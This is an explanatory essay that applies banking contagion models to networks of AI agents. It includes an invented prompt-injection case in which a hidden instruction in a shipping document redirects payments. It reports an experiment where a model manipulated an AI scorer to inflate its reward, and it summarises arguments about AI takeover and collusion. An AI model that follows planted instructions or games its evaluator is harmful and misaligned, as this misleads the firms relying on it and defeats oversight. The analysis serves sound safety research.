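# Whether many AI agents defending against each other produce stability or contagion

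## The question and the terms needed to answer it

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, messages or accounts, instead of only answering questions. Businesses and private users have begun to let their agents deal with other people's agents, and some agents have the job of guarding against the rest. Such a group might be safer than a lone agent because the others can help contain one agent's failure, or more dangerous because a failure can spread between any two agents that work together. Researchers in AI safety and computer security disagree about which effect is stronger, and economists have studied much the same question about banks for decades.

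In an invented case, five firms each have one agent. A retailer's agent orders goods from a supplier's agent. A freight carrier's agent arranges deliveries with both. A bank's agent watches the retailer's account and can hold back a payment. A security company's agent, under contract to the other four firms, keeps trying to break into their agents to find weak spots before a criminal does. An attacker then hides an instruction in a shipping document. The carrier's agent reads the document, follows the instruction, and tells the retailer's agent that the supplier has moved to a new bank account.

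The trouble could end there. The bank's agent has no record of the new account, so it could hold the payment and alert the retailer, and the security company's agent could trace the false message back to the carrier. But the retailer's agent has received a thousand correct messages from the carrier, so it may change the account number and attach the shipping document to its payment request as proof. If the bank's agent runs on the same model as the carrier's, the hidden instruction may well work on it too.

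Much of the technology for such a case already exists. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes OpenClaw, an open-source framework for building agents that was released in January 2026. Its agents could check in to flights, work through customer-service systems and manage personal accounts on the open web, without a preset list of parties they could deal with. The paper also cites work by the UK's AI Security Institute on the tools that agents fetch through a common standard called MCP. The share of those tools showing signs of AI authorship rose from 6 percent in early 2025 to 62 percent a year later. An agent choosing among these tools is increasingly likely to pick one that another agent wrote, and no review board removes tools that secretly copy the data passing through them.

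### Stability or contagion

People who expect stability think that many agents will hold each other in check, so that no single failure or aggressor prevails. The fullest versions of this view concern AI far more powerful than the freight carrier's. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, replies to a widely read scenario in which a single superhuman AI outgrows every rival and kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. He objects that the leader's powers grow enormously in the scenario while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors and air filters into buildings by then. In his view the defence does not have to be perfect, because an AI already in a strong position has a lot to lose, and a high chance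 that its attack would even partly fail is a reason not to attack.

Buterin's argument requires that the leading AI not already control the local forces that provide physical security, not be able to hack everyone's defences at once, and not dominate information so completely that nobody bothers to defend themselves. On hacking, he expects defence to win eventually, since a software developer with access to the same bug-finding agents as the attackers can find the flaws before releasing the code. He grants that this is more optimistic than the mainstream view among cybersecurity experts, and he calls the whole argument speculative. In an earlier essay, *d/acc* (2025), he expects that where defence is hard, a period of war of all against all will end in rule by the strongest. Having many powers is therefore not enough for stability. Defence must also be easy, and whether it will be is an open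 empirical question.

*The Polarity Problem*, by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, gives a different argument for plurality. Suppose each new superintelligent AI has a ten percent chance of sharing humanity's values. If one of them defeats all the others, humanity has a ten percent chance of a friendly ruler. If a large population survives, roughly a tenth of it will be on humanity's side, and humans may also gain some influence by joining coalitions, as small states do. With fifty AIs whose values are independent, the chance that at least one is friendly is 1 − 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or about 99.5 percent. If all fifty got their values from one shared model, so that either all or none were friendly, the chance would drop back to ten percent. One friendly AI in fifty may also not be enough, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein refer to a critical mass. They worry most about persistent conflict,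 in which humans could die as bystanders to a war between AIs, and they prefer many powers only tentatively.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) offers a legal version of the idea. It proposes a legal form for companies run by AIs, and argues that a large number of such companies would all profit from trade and order. They would then have a motive to defend that order together, even against one of their own that had behaved well only until it was strong enough not to. By September 2026, a simpler form of the idea had reached the news in Bomey and Sabin's *The solution to the AI safety crisis is more AI* (2026).

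The case for contagion starts from the connections between agents. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, is probably the standard survey of the dangers. Its central observation about networks is that a system can work as intended when tested alone and still contribute to serious harm once connected to other systems. Hammond, Chan and colleagues expect networks of AI agents to be larger than human ones because anyone can copy software, faster because agents read and act quickly, and denser because a general-purpose agent can interact with almost anything.

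In one of two small experiments in the survey, Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. After each rewrite, the model used the new text to answer ten factual questions about each article. The share of correct answers fell from about 96 percent at the start to under 60 percent by the eighth rewrite, with no attacker involved. This shows that individually tolerable errors can add up along a chain. The experiment gives little evidence of how fast errors build up among current agents, because the model is several generations old and the chain had no step for checking a rewrite against the original.

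The other experiment is relevant to agents that check other agents. Researchers trained a small language model on 120 invented documents describing how hidden commands can manipulate such models, then asked it to write film reviews that would earn the highest possible score. It tried to manipulate the scorer in 4 percent of cases when told that the scorer was another language model, and never when it expected a human. Some attempts produced a score of 1,000 on a scale that ended at 10. The researchers had planted the necessary knowledge, so the experiment supports only limited conclusions about ordinary models. The result still matters for the stability view because a guard has to read what it guards against, and hidden commands in that text could manipulate it.

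Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, argues that securing each agent separately would miss threats that exist only between agents, such as secret collusion or an attack whose parts each look harmless. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, likewise hold that building well-behaved AI one model at a time is not enough. However, Hammond and colleagues allow that a system of many agents could be made more robust than a single agent if its designers use the extra agents to tolerate faults.

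The two camps are partly talking about different events. Buterin asks whether one aggressor can defeat everybody else, while Hammond and colleagues mostly ask whether a fault in one place spreads to many others. A network could withstand one of these and not the other. For example, five equally strong rivals may deter each other perfectly and still all fail because of the same bad software update. Explaining when this happens requires more precise terms.

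### The vocabulary of networks

A network consists of nodes, which here are agents or banks, and the links between them. A link is any relation through which one node's failure can reach another: a message channel, granted access, a debt or a dependence. The retailer's agent has a link to the carrier's agent because it acts on the carrier's messages. Links can also be indirect. Schroeder de Witt counts agents as interacting when they change a shared environment, so two agents that never exchange a message are linked if one reads a database that the other writes to.

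An agent's degree is the number of links it has. The retailer's agent has degree four, since it deals with the supplier, the carrier, the bank and the security company, while the bank's agent has degree two. The network's topology is the pattern of its links. Five agents in a ring have five links, and each agent has degree two. In a star, four links join a central agent to the rest, and a failure at any other agent can spread only through the centre. In a complete network, ten links join every agent to every other, so a failure at one can spread directly to any of the rest. Separate clusters have no links between them. It isn't obvious which pattern is safest, and for banks the answer depends on the size of the first loss.

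The shock is the first loss, error or compromise, before anything spreads. An agent is compromised if an attacker controls it or if it acts on a planted falsehood. In the invented case, the shock is the compromise of the carrier's agent. The retailer's agent is also compromised once it acts on the false account number, even though no attacker has interacted with it directly.

A node's buffer is what it can lose or withstand before it fails. A bank with assets of 100 and debts of 92 has capital of 8 as its buffer, so it survives a loss of 5 and fails at a loss of 9. For the retailer's agent, a buffer might be a rule to call the supplier on a number already on file before changing any payment details, and a backup of the old records. Such a rule stops some false messages and misses others, and nobody can calculate how much protection it gives from a balance sheet.

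Contagion is failure that passes from node to node along links, as when the carrier's false message leads the retailer's agent astray. Common exposure means that many nodes depend on the same thing, so one fault can hit them together without passing along links. For example, the carrier's and the bank's agents might run on the same foundation model, a large trained model on which developers build many different agents. A faulty update to that model could make both agents misread account numbers, even though they have no link. Such dependence is already heavy. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, accounted for 88 percent of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces. Contagion and common exposure can also combine, as in the bad ending of the story, where the shipping document travelled along links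 and then worked a second time because of a shared weakness.

### From banks to agents

Banking has models of all this because banks lend to one another, so one bank's failure causes losses at others, and those losses can be added up in money. Bank supervisors also had good reason to estimate such losses before they happened. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), written by two US Federal Reserve economists in a personal capacity, begins with the standard formula for a single loan, in which expected loss equals the probability of default, times the share of the money lost in a default, times the amount owed. A loan of $10 million with a 2 percent chance of default and a 40 percent loss if it defaults has an expected loss of $80,000. The bank covers that average loss through the interest it charges. It holds capital for much worse outcomes, and the international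 Basel rules set the amount to cover a loss that a bank should exceed only once in a thousand cases. But a bank can calculate all this correctly for each loan and still fail, because its borrowers all depend on the same economy or because trouble at other banks spreads to it, so economists also had to model the banking system as a whole.

Nagaraj and Lee apply the formula to an agent by multiplying the probability of a harmful action by its severity and its reach. Their monograph is preliminary and its numbers are illustrative, so it is useful for its structure. The table below draws on their list of correspondences and extends it to the links between agents.

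| Among banks | Among agents | In the five-firm case |
|---|---|---|
| A loan to another bank | Trust granted to another agent | The retailer's agent acts on the carrier's messages |
| The amount owed | The reach of that trust | Those messages can change where a payment goes |
| Capital | Checking and recovery | A call to the supplier; a backup of the old records |
| Default | Compromise | The carrier's agent follows the planted instruction |
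| The share of a loan that the lender never recovers | Harm that remains after detection and repair | Money that has already left the account |
| Many loans that depend on the same economy | Many agents that run on the same model | The carrier's and the bank's agents misread the same text |
| Independent review of a bank's models | Red-teaming, in which testers attack an agent to find its flaws | The security company's agent probes the other four |

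The row on capital makes the loosest comparison. Nagaraj and Lee argue that agents have no real equivalent, because capital covers a loss of money with money, and later income can replace what was lost. Nothing can make a leaked customer list secret again. Checking and recovery resemble capital only in that they determine how much a node can take before it fails, which is the property most network models need.

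The mapping from banks to agents is weak in three places. When a bank fails, its creditors divide the loss among them, but an attacker who controls an agent can send the same malicious message at full strength to every agent that trusts it. Agents may also share one model to a degree that has no close parallel in banks' holdings. Finally, the credit models that Nagaraj and Lee start from treat the economy as a force without a strategy, whereas an attacker can choose which agent to attack, study its defences and go around them.

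## How networks of banks absorb a small loss and spread a large one

Banks hold deposits with one another partly as insurance. A bank whose customers withdraw more than usual can draw on its deposits at a bank whose customers withdraw less, and the roles can reverse another week. But when a bank fails, the others lose part of what they had deposited there. *Financial Contagion* (Allen and Gale, 2000) presents one of the first formal models in which the same links both insure banks against withdrawals and spread losses between them.

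### Links as insurance

The model has four regions, A to D, whose banks put depositors' money into two assets. The short asset is as good as cash. The long asset pays well if a bank holds it to the end, but returns less than it cost if the bank sells early. Some depositors need their money early and the rest can wait. In normal times, two regions have many early withdrawals while the other two have few, so banks that hold deposits in each other's regions can always cover the extra withdrawals.

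Allen and Gale compare three patterns of deposits among banks in four regions, A, B, C and D. In the complete network, the banks of each region hold deposits in all three other regions. In the ring, A holds deposits in B, B in C, C in D, and D in A. In the third pattern, A and B hold deposits in each other, C and D do the same, and nothing connects the two pairs. All three patterns work equally well in normal times. Allen and Gale then suppose that region A has somewhat more early withdrawals than usual and no other region has fewer, so the whole system is short of cash. The banks had given this event a probability of zero, so they hadn't prepared for it.

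Every bank wants to avoid selling its long asset, so it first withdraws its deposits from other regions. Since all the banks do this at once, the withdrawals cancel out and none of them gains any cash. The banks in A then have to start selling their long asset. They can sell only so much, because they must keep enough to pay patient depositors at least as much later as impatient ones get today. Otherwise the patient depositors will withdraw today too. Allen and Gale call the cash a bank can raise within this limit its buffer. If the extra withdrawals exceed the buffer, the banks in A fail, and every deposit held there loses some of its value.

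In the ring, only D has deposits in A, so D takes the whole loss. If the loss exceeds D's buffer, D also fails, sells its long asset at a low price and passes a bigger loss to C, which fails and passes a still bigger one to B, so all four regions fail. In the complete network, three regions share the loss, and each has only half as much deposited in A as D had in the ring. The same shock may then not exceed the buffer of any region outside A. In the pairs, A may cause B to fail, but the loss can't spread to C or D.

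The crisis reaches one region in the complete network, four in the ring and two in the pairs, so adding links does not steadily increase or reduce the damage. The complete network is safer than the ring because it divides the loss among the other regions, even though each region holds 50% more in total in other regions' banks. Allen and Gale add that banks free to lend to anyone might still choose to lend in a ring, so being able to spread risk does not guarantee that they will.

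### Solving for all banks at once

The surprise in this story is a small one. To compare it with a large one, we need to work out exactly who pays what, and that is awkward when debts run in a circle. What bank 1 can pay depends on what bank 5 pays it, which may in turn depend on what bank 1 paid to bank 2. Eisenberg and Noe (2001), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, solved this with a simple rule. Each bank pays the smaller of what it owes and what it has:

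p<sub>i</sub> = min( D<sub>i</sub> , c<sub>i</sub> + Σ<sub>j</sub> s<sub>ji</sub> p<sub>j</sub> )

Here p<sub>i</sub> is the total that bank i pays to the other banks, D<sub>i</sub> is what it owes them, and c<sub>i</sub> is its own cash. The share of bank j's debts owed to bank i is s<sub>ji</sub>, so the sum is everything bank i receives from the other banks. Each bank has one such equation, and all of them must hold at once. The rule reflects ordinary bankruptcy law. A bank never pays out more than it has, its shareholders get nothing until its lenders are paid in full, and lenders of equal rank share a shortfall in proportion to their claims.

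Eisenberg and Noe proved that a solution always exists and that, under mild conditions, there is only one. Their 1999 draft gives an example with more than one solution. Two banks have no cash and owe each other 1.00. The books balance if both pay in full, if both pay nothing, or if both pay 0.37. If one of the banks has a single cent, however, full payment is the only solution, because in any other that bank would be keeping a cent while still in debt.

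The draft also has a procedure for finding the solution. It starts by assuming that every bank is paid in full and identifies those that still cannot meet their debts. It then recalculates with those banks paying what they can, and repeats until a round brings no new failures. Each extra round requires at least one new failure, so a system of five banks needs only a handful of rounds. The round in which a bank fails also shows how exposed it is to other banks' failures. A bank that fails in the third round could meet its debts until other banks failed.

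Real banks also have to pay depositors, staff and tax offices, and in the example below they pay these outside creditors first. To adapt the rule, we redefine c<sub>i</sub> as a bank's cash minus the outside creditors' claims, which can be a negative amount. The bank pays the other banks zero whenever the formula gives a negative number.

### Five banks and two losses

Suppose five banks each owe 10 to other banks in the group and are owed 10 by them. Each has 2 in spare cash after setting aside what it owes outside creditors. Bank 1 then loses 7 on an investment. Its spare cash covers only 2 of the loss, so its outside creditors will take the first 5 of whatever the other banks pay it.

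In the complete network, each bank owes 2.5 to each of the other four. Bank 1 receives 10, pays 5 to its outside creditors and has 5 left, half of the 10 it owes the other banks. So each of them receives 1.25 from bank 1 instead of 2.5. Each has 2 in spare cash, which covers the loss of 1.25, so all four pay their debts in full and only bank 1 fails.

In the ring, each bank owes its whole 10 to the next bank, and bank 5 owes its 10 to bank 1. Bank 1 again pays 5. Bank 2 adds its own 2 and can pay 7, so it fails. Bank 3 adds 2 and can pay 9, so it fails as well. Bank 4 adds 2 and has 11, so it pays its 10 and survives with 1 to spare. Three banks have failed, and bank 5 loses nothing.

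In the last pattern, the only interbank debts of banks 1 and 2 are to each other, and the other three banks deal only among themselves. If bank 2 paid 10, bank 1 could pay its outside creditors the 5 it owes them and pay bank 2 the other 5. But bank 2 would then have only 7 to pay bank 1, which would have 2 left for bank 2 after paying its outside creditors. Bank 2 could then pay only 4, which is less than bank 1 owes its outside creditors, so bank 1 could pay bank 2 nothing. In the end, bank 2 pays its last 2, which goes to bank 1's outside creditors and leaves them 3 short. Both banks fail, and the other three are unaffected.

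If bank 1 loses 20 instead of 7, it is 18 short. Even if every other bank paid it in full, its outside creditors would take all 10 and still be owed more. So it pays the other banks nothing, whatever the pattern.

In the complete network, each of the other four banks is now missing 2.5, which is more than its spare 2, so all of them fail. Each can still pay the same total, p, and receives three-quarters of p from the other three, so p = 2 + ¾p, which gives p = 8. In the ring, bank 2 has only its own 2 to pay, bank 3 has 4, bank 4 has 6 and bank 5 has 8, and all five banks fail there too. When banks 1 and 2 stand apart, bank 2 pays its 2 and both fail, but the other three are again unaffected.

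| Pattern | Failures after a loss of 7 | Outside creditors lose | Failures after a loss of 20 | Outside creditors lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete network | 1 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Ring | 3 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Banks 1 and 2 cut off | 2 | 3 | 2 | 16 |

Compared with the complete network, cutting off the first two banks causes one more failure after the small loss and prevents three after the large one. However, bank 1's depositors and other outside creditors lose more after the large loss. The clearing rule only moves losses around, so these creditors bear whatever the banks' spare cash does not cover. That cash covers 10 of the 20 when all five banks are connected, but only 4 when the first two are cut off.

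### The threshold

The five banks have 10 in spare cash between them, and this total is the threshold between a small loss and a large one. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015) proved in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* that if n banks of the same size each have spare cash s and one of them suffers a loss, the threshold is n × s. For losses below the threshold, the complete network is the safest and the ring is the most fragile. For losses above it, the complete network is as bad as the ring, and a system with only weak ties between its parts does better than either. The theorem makes precise a 2009 conjecture by Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England that dense financial networks are "robust-yet-fragile".

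In the five-bank ring, bank 2 fails once the loss exceeds 4, bank 3 once it exceeds 6, bank 4 once it exceeds 8 and bank 5 once it exceeds 10, so an observer would see the trouble growing. In the complete network, any loss from just above 2 up to 10 causes one bank to fail, and any loss above 10 causes all five to fail together. A supervisor who had seen many losses stop at one bank in that network would therefore have learned very little about what a slightly larger loss would do.

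Acemoglu and colleagues explain the switch from absorbing losses to spreading them by two things that can absorb a loss. One is the spare cash of the healthy banks, which a complete network uses best because it can reach all of it. The other is the failed bank's outside creditors, who can bear part of the loss before it spreads further. Weakly connected networks place more of the loss on these creditors. Once the spare cash is too small to absorb the loss, exposing more banks to it causes more failures.

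This holds only if the debts between banks are large enough. If each of the five banks owed and lent 6 instead of 10, each of bank 1's creditors in the complete network would lose 1.5 from the loss of 20, and they would all survive. Acemoglu and colleagues also show that the switch is less abrupt when banks can raise money by selling part of their investments. If two banks suffer losses at once, the threshold for each falls from 10 to 5, so although the complete network could absorb one loss of 7, two bring down all five banks.

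For uneven networks, Acemoglu and colleagues measure which banks are in danger by their "harmonic distance" from the failed bank. A bank's distance is one plus the average distance of the banks that owe it money, weighted by how much each owes, with the failed bank itself at zero. In the ring, bank 2 is at distance 1 from bank 1 and bank 5 is at distance 4. In the complete network, all four other banks are at distance 4, since 1 + ¾ × 4 = 4. After the loss of 20, each bank could still pay exactly its distance times its spare cash of 2. Since each owed 10, any bank closer than 5 had to fail. Banks 3 to 5 in the divided network were safe because no chain of debts connected them to bank 1, which puts them infinitely far away. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that this measure identifies dangerous banks better than the standard scores of how central a bank is, because those scores suit networks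 in which effects add up, and the effects of debts don't.

### The number of links and the size of each

Few real networks are either complete or perfect rings. Gai and Kapadia (2010), in *Contagion in financial networks*, studied networks of arbitrary structure and found that contagion is most likely at intermediate levels of connectivity. At high levels it is rare, but when it does spread, it reaches almost every bank.

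Suppose, using the numbers from the five-bank example, that a bank lends 10 in total, split equally among its borrowers, can absorb a loss of 2, and recovers nothing from a borrower that fails. With four borrowers, one failure costs it 2.5 and it fails. With six, one failure costs it 1.67 and it survives. If banks have very few links, most would fail if a single borrower did, but the network is too fragmented for failures to spread far. With somewhat more links, the vulnerable banks are connected to one another and a failure can spread widely. With many links, hardly any bank is vulnerable to a single failure, so contagion seldom starts. But if a few banks fail together, some other bank will have lent to several of them and can fail from the combined loss, and in a dense network every other bank soon has several failed borrowers too.

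The financial system withstood some fairly large shocks before 2007, which reassured people. Gai and Kapadia conclude that this record was a poor guide to how the system would handle later shocks, because in their model two shocks of the same size can have completely different results depending on where they land.

In *Financial Networks and Contagion*, Elliott, Golub and Jackson (2014) distinguish the number of counterparties an organisation has from its total exposure to them. In their model, organisations own shares in each other instead of lending, and an organisation whose value drops below a critical level suffers an additional loss. If total exposure is fixed, adding counterparties at first gives losses more paths to spread, but eventually makes the loss passed along each path too small to do harm. Increasing total exposure makes organisations more sensitive to each other's losses,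 but it also makes each less dependent on its own investments, so a first failure becomes less likely. The danger is greatest at intermediate levels of both, where organisations have enough counterparties for losses to spread and enough exposure to each for those losses to do damage.

Jackson and Pernoud (2020) point out in *Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* that a bank whose shares lose value can hurt its owners without failing, whereas a debt passes on no loss until the borrower cannot pay. An agent that has not been compromised but does its work slightly worse than usual is more like the bank whose shares have fallen than the borrower who cannot pay.

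### How large is contagion between real banks?

The main objection to this account is that contagion seldom seems to happen in the data. Upper (2011), in *Simulation methods to assess the danger of contagion in interbank markets*, reviewed many studies that use actual or estimated loans between a country's banks to simulate the failure of one bank and count how many others fail as a result. He concluded that contagious defaults are unlikely, though he could not rule them out everywhere, and that they could bring down a substantial part of a banking system if they did occur. He also warned that such simulations are better at showing whether contagion is possible than at forecasting how far it would spread.

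Glasserman and Young (2015), in *How likely is contagion in financial networks?*, reached a similar conclusion by deriving limits on contagion that hold for any pattern of links. For one bank's default to bring down a given group of others, the part of its shortfall that falls on banks has to exceed the group's combined net worth. This condition is hard to meet because depositors and other outsiders hold much of a bank's debt and share the shortfall. For example, if outsiders held half of bank 1's debt and ranked equally with the banks, bank 1 in the complete network would have to lose more than 18, instead of 10, before the others failed. In many cases, the banks in the group are more likely to fail from losses on their own investments than from the first bank's default.

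Different assumptions explain part of the gap between this result and the more pessimistic theoretical ones. Acemoglu and colleagues observe that Glasserman and Young's model has no outside creditors who must be paid first, which in effect caps the shock and so the contagion. Banks' dealings with each other are also substantial. Jackson and Pernoud cite an estimate that US bank holding companies have 23 percent of their assets and 48 percent of their liabilities within the country's financial system. Still, I find no reason in these models to think that unpaid debts between banks, by themselves, usually do more damage than the original losses.

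However, unpaid debts are rarely the only source of loss when a bank fails, as Glasserman and Young themselves emphasize. Failure also brings legal fees, halts business, and forces the bank to sell assets at low prices. Suppose that each failure among the five banks destroys another 4. After the small loss of 7, bank 1 in the complete network can then pay the others a total of 1 instead of 5. Each of them loses 2.25, and all five banks fail, because the combined loss of 11 exceeds the 10 that the system could absorb.

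Banks may also own the same assets. If a fall in house prices has cost every bank 1.5, each can absorb only another 0.5, and the threshold drops from 10 to 2.5. A loss of 3 at bank 1 is then enough to bring down the complete network. A simulation in which one bank fails while the rest are healthy leaves out this effect. Jackson and Pernoud cite evidence that banks with similar investments are also more likely to lend to each other, so banks that share a loss also tend to owe each other money. Forced sales can push the prices of shared assets down further.

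Lost confidence, by contrast, can stop banks from paying each other without any new loss. In the example of two banks without cash, both could pay in full or both could pay nothing, depending only on what each expected of the other. Jackson and Pernoud treat a jump from a good solution to a bad one as a separate kind of systemic risk, with bank runs and frozen credit markets as examples. Costs of failure make multiple solutions more common. Besting, Hoefer and Huth (2026) give an efficient method for calculating the worst solution in a broad class of models that includes such costs, so a supervisor who knows the debts could at least find out how bad a panic might get.

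The objection therefore holds against the narrow claim that one bank's unpaid debts will usually make the others fail. It is weaker against the threshold itself, because the costs of failure and shared losses use up the same spare cash. The simulations Upper reviewed were not built to measure how often these costs and losses use up enough of it for losses to spread.

### What an agent would need as a buffer

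The threshold would apply to AI agents only if their buffers behaved like the banks' spare cash in the example. Each loss reduces that cash by a known amount, and each creditor loses less when more creditors share the loss.

Some agent failures work this way. Suppose five agents each handle 100 requests an hour and have room for 30 more. If one breaks down, the other four can each take on 25 of its requests. If two break down, the remaining three would each have to take on about 67, which is more than they can handle. Spreading the work widely helps until the agents' combined spare capacity runs out.

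A planted falsehood, by contrast, affects every recipient in full, as if each of bank 1's four creditors had lost 5 instead of 1.25. All four would fail, even after the small loss. Additional links would then expose more banks without reducing any bank's loss, and the complete network would lose its advantage over the ring. An agent that weighs many independent sources before it acts is the exception, since one false message among ten may not change its decision.

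Checks also differ from cash because using them doesn't necessarily deplete them. A bank that starts with a buffer of 2 and absorbs a loss of 1.25 has 0.75 left, but an agent that has caught one false message may be just as good at catching the next, or may miss it completely. The branching ratio, which is the average number of further agents that each compromised agent compromises, is a better measure of how such failures spread than the sum of the buffers. An agent's careful checking protects the others only if the agent warns them and they believe the warning.

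Nagaraj and Lee argue that agents have no equivalent of capital, partly because some harm is permanent. Their second reason is that capital needs losses in a common unit, while an agent might leak a password, misdirect a payment and break a privacy rule in one session. Any exchange rate between these harms would contain a hidden value judgement. Their third reason is that the protections around an agent aren't interchangeable, whereas a dollar of capital offsets a dollar of loss wherever the loss occurs. Hours of human review cannot make up for a missing backup, and an off switch helps only if somebody notices the problem in time.

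The paper also derives a theorem about permanent harm. If an institution sets a strict enough limit on irreversible harm, no amount of spending on detection and repair can meet it, and the institution has to prevent the action. The proof assumes that review cannot intercept the irreversible action. That assumption fails in the five-firm case, because the bank's agent can hold a payment before the money leaves. It fits better where an agent can publish a file or delete a database without a pause. The theorem is therefore a good argument for building in pauses, provided that whoever reviews the action during a pause can spot the fraud.

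When the harm is a loss of money, the comparison with capital is much closer. A firm could cap its purchasing agent's daily spending and keep a reserve of that size, which would absorb losses as a bank's cash does. Disconnecting the carrier's agent would also protect the other four firms, just as cutting off banks 1 and 2 protected the other three, but the carrier's customers would still be waiting for their deliveries.

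## When opposing exposures cancel out

Banks that owe each other money can reduce their possible losses by netting the debts, without having to stop doing business together. Suppose A owes B 100 and B owes A 90. If A goes bankrupt and the debts are separate, B may have to pay its 90 in full and then wait with A's other creditors for a fraction of its 100. If the two have agreed to net their debts, B pays nothing and has a claim of 10, so it can lose at most 10.

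Netting can be bilateral, between two parties, or multilateral, among three or more. If A owes B 100, B owes C 100 and C owes A 100, no two of them have debts to set off against each other, but all three debts can be cancelled without making anyone richer or poorer. The debts don't have to be equal. In an example from *Post-trade netting and contagion* (Veraart and Zhang, 2025), one bank owes a second 8, the second owes a third 10, and the third owes the first 9. Taking 8 off each debt leaves debts of 0, 2 and 1. Total debt falls from 27 to 3, while the difference between what each bank owes and is owed stays the same. Specialist companies now do this for banks, a service called portfolio compression. They collect the banks' positions, calculate which contracts could be removed, and make the changes only if every participant agrees.

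In the earlier five-bank example, every bank owed the others 10 and was owed 10, so netting could have cancelled all the debts between them. Only bank 1 would then have failed, even after the loss of 20. But its outside creditors would have lost 18, compared with 10 in the complete network. After the loss of 7, they would have lost 5 instead of nothing. Like cutting off banks 1 and 2, netting protects the other banks by leaving more of the loss with these creditors.

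### The central clearing house

A central clearing house nets debts among many parties by standing between them. When one dealer sells a contract to another, the clearing house buys it from the seller and sells it to the buyer. Each dealer then has a single balance with the clearing house, so gains on some trades offset losses on others, even if the original partners were different. In the circle of three equal debts, each dealer owes the clearing house 100 and is owed 100 by it, so the debts cancel.

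After the 2008 crisis, American and European regulators pushed banks to clear more of their derivatives through clearing houses. However, Duffie and Zhu (2011), in *Does a Central Clearing Counterparty Reduce Counterparty Risk?*, showed that clearing one class of contract centrally can increase the average exposure to a partner's default. A 2009 draft by Duffie and Zhu gives a simple example. Dealer A stands to lose $100 million to dealer B on credit default swaps, which pay out if some borrower defaults, and B stands to lose $150 million to A on interest-rate swaps. After netting, B stands to lose only $50 million. If the credit default swaps move to a clearing house, they no longer offset the interest-rate swaps, and the most that one dealer can lose to the other rises to $150 million.

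To find out when the gain outweighs this loss, Duffie and Zhu consider N dealers who trade K similar classes of contract. In each class, the balance between two dealers on some future day is uncertain. It follows a normal distribution around zero, with the same spread for every class and pair, and all the balances are independent. A dealer loses from a partner's default only if the balance is in the dealer's favour, and the expected size of such a balance is proportional to the spread. Adding up K independent balances multiplies the spread by √K instead of K, because some of them cancel. Measured in units of one class with one partner, a dealer with N − 1 partners therefore has an expected exposure of

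(N − 1)√K.

If a clearing house takes over one class, the dealer still nets the other K − 1 classes with each partner separately, and it nets the cleared class across all N − 1 partners at once. Its expected exposure becomes

(N − 1)√(K − 1) + √(N − 1).

The second amount is smaller than the first if √(N − 1) × (√K − √(K − 1)) is greater than 1. Since (√K − √(K − 1)) × (√K + √(K − 1)) = 1, that is the same as requiring

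√(N − 1) > √K + √(K − 1).

With four classes, the right-hand side is 3.73, so N − 1 must exceed 13.9 and central clearing reduces exposure only with at least 15 dealers. Exposure would rise from 18 to 18.6 with ten dealers and fall from 38 to 37.3 with twenty.

Duffie and Zhu's draft also covers classes that are not equally risky. For the eight dealers then working on a clearing house for credit default swaps, they calculate that it would lower exposure only if those swaps carried at least 88 percent as much exposure as all other classes combined. With 26 dealers, the threshold drops to about 42 percent, but Duffie and Zhu still thought it hard to argue that the swaps had reached it. One clearing house for all classes avoids the problem, and their published paper shows that splitting classes between several clearing houses always leaves exposures higher than clearing them all in one. A follow-up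 with more general trading patterns, *Does central clearing reduce counterparty risk in realistic financial networks?*, finds that when a few dealers trade many classes, clearing one class can make exposures larger on average and more variable.

Partial clearing can also undo netting within a single class. *Unintended Consequences of Regulating Central Clearing* (D'Erasmo, Erol and Ordoñez, 2025) gives an example in which A owes D 3 and D owes A 2, so D's exposure is 1. If they clear only the debt of 2, D's exposure rises to 3. Using confidential data on the six largest US banks, D'Erasmo and colleagues find that circles of exposure among these banks have persisted. The largest banks' share of cleared derivatives fell from over 95 percent in 2019 to under 80 percent by the end of 2022, as smaller banks cleared more. In their model, a panic in which no bank pays can start only where there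 are circles of exposure, and uneven clearing can then expose more banks to it. They estimate that such a panic has become less likely to start but may spread further if it does.

### When cancelling debts makes contagion worse

Compression reduces the debts through which one bank's failure can hurt others, but it can still do harm because it also changes who bears a loss. Suppose A owes B 10, B owes C 10 and C owes A 10, and A also owes 10 to D, a bank outside the circle. B, C and D can each absorb a loss of 4. After bad investments, A has 4 in cash plus the 10 that C pays it. Without compression, A owes 20, so it pays B and D 7 each. Both lose 3 and survive.

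If A, B and C had cancelled their circle of debts beforehand, A would have had 4 in cash and owed 10 to D alone. D would have lost 6 and failed. A is 6 short in both cases, but compression shifts B's half of the shortfall to D. As Mayo and Wellman (2021) describe in *A Strategic Analysis of Portfolio Compression*, compression removes paths along which defaults spread, but it also limits the ability of parts of the network to absorb an insolvent member's losses.

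D had no say in the cancellation, and A, B and C had no reason to refuse it, since B was better off, C received its money either way, and A failed either way. In *Portfolio Compression*, Schuldenzucker, Seuken and Battiston (2018) construct a similar case, in which every participating bank prefers a compression that harms the system as a whole. In their simulations, compression can make a system more resilient to small shocks and more vulnerable to large ones. But compression doesn't always make large shocks worse. If A had also lost its last 4 in cash, B and D would both have failed with the circle in place, and only D would have failed without it. *Portfolio Compression in Financial Networks*, a later paper presented by Schuldenzucker (2020), reports that the effects depend on the details of the system in a complex way and can reverse more than once.

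However, Veraart (2022), in *When does portfolio compression reduce systemic risk?*, proves that compression always reduces systemic risk if no participating bank defaults. In the example, the harm came from A, which took part and then failed. Veraart and Zhang show that no bank fails through contagion if all banks take part and reduce their total debts as far as possible, but they consider full participation unlikely.

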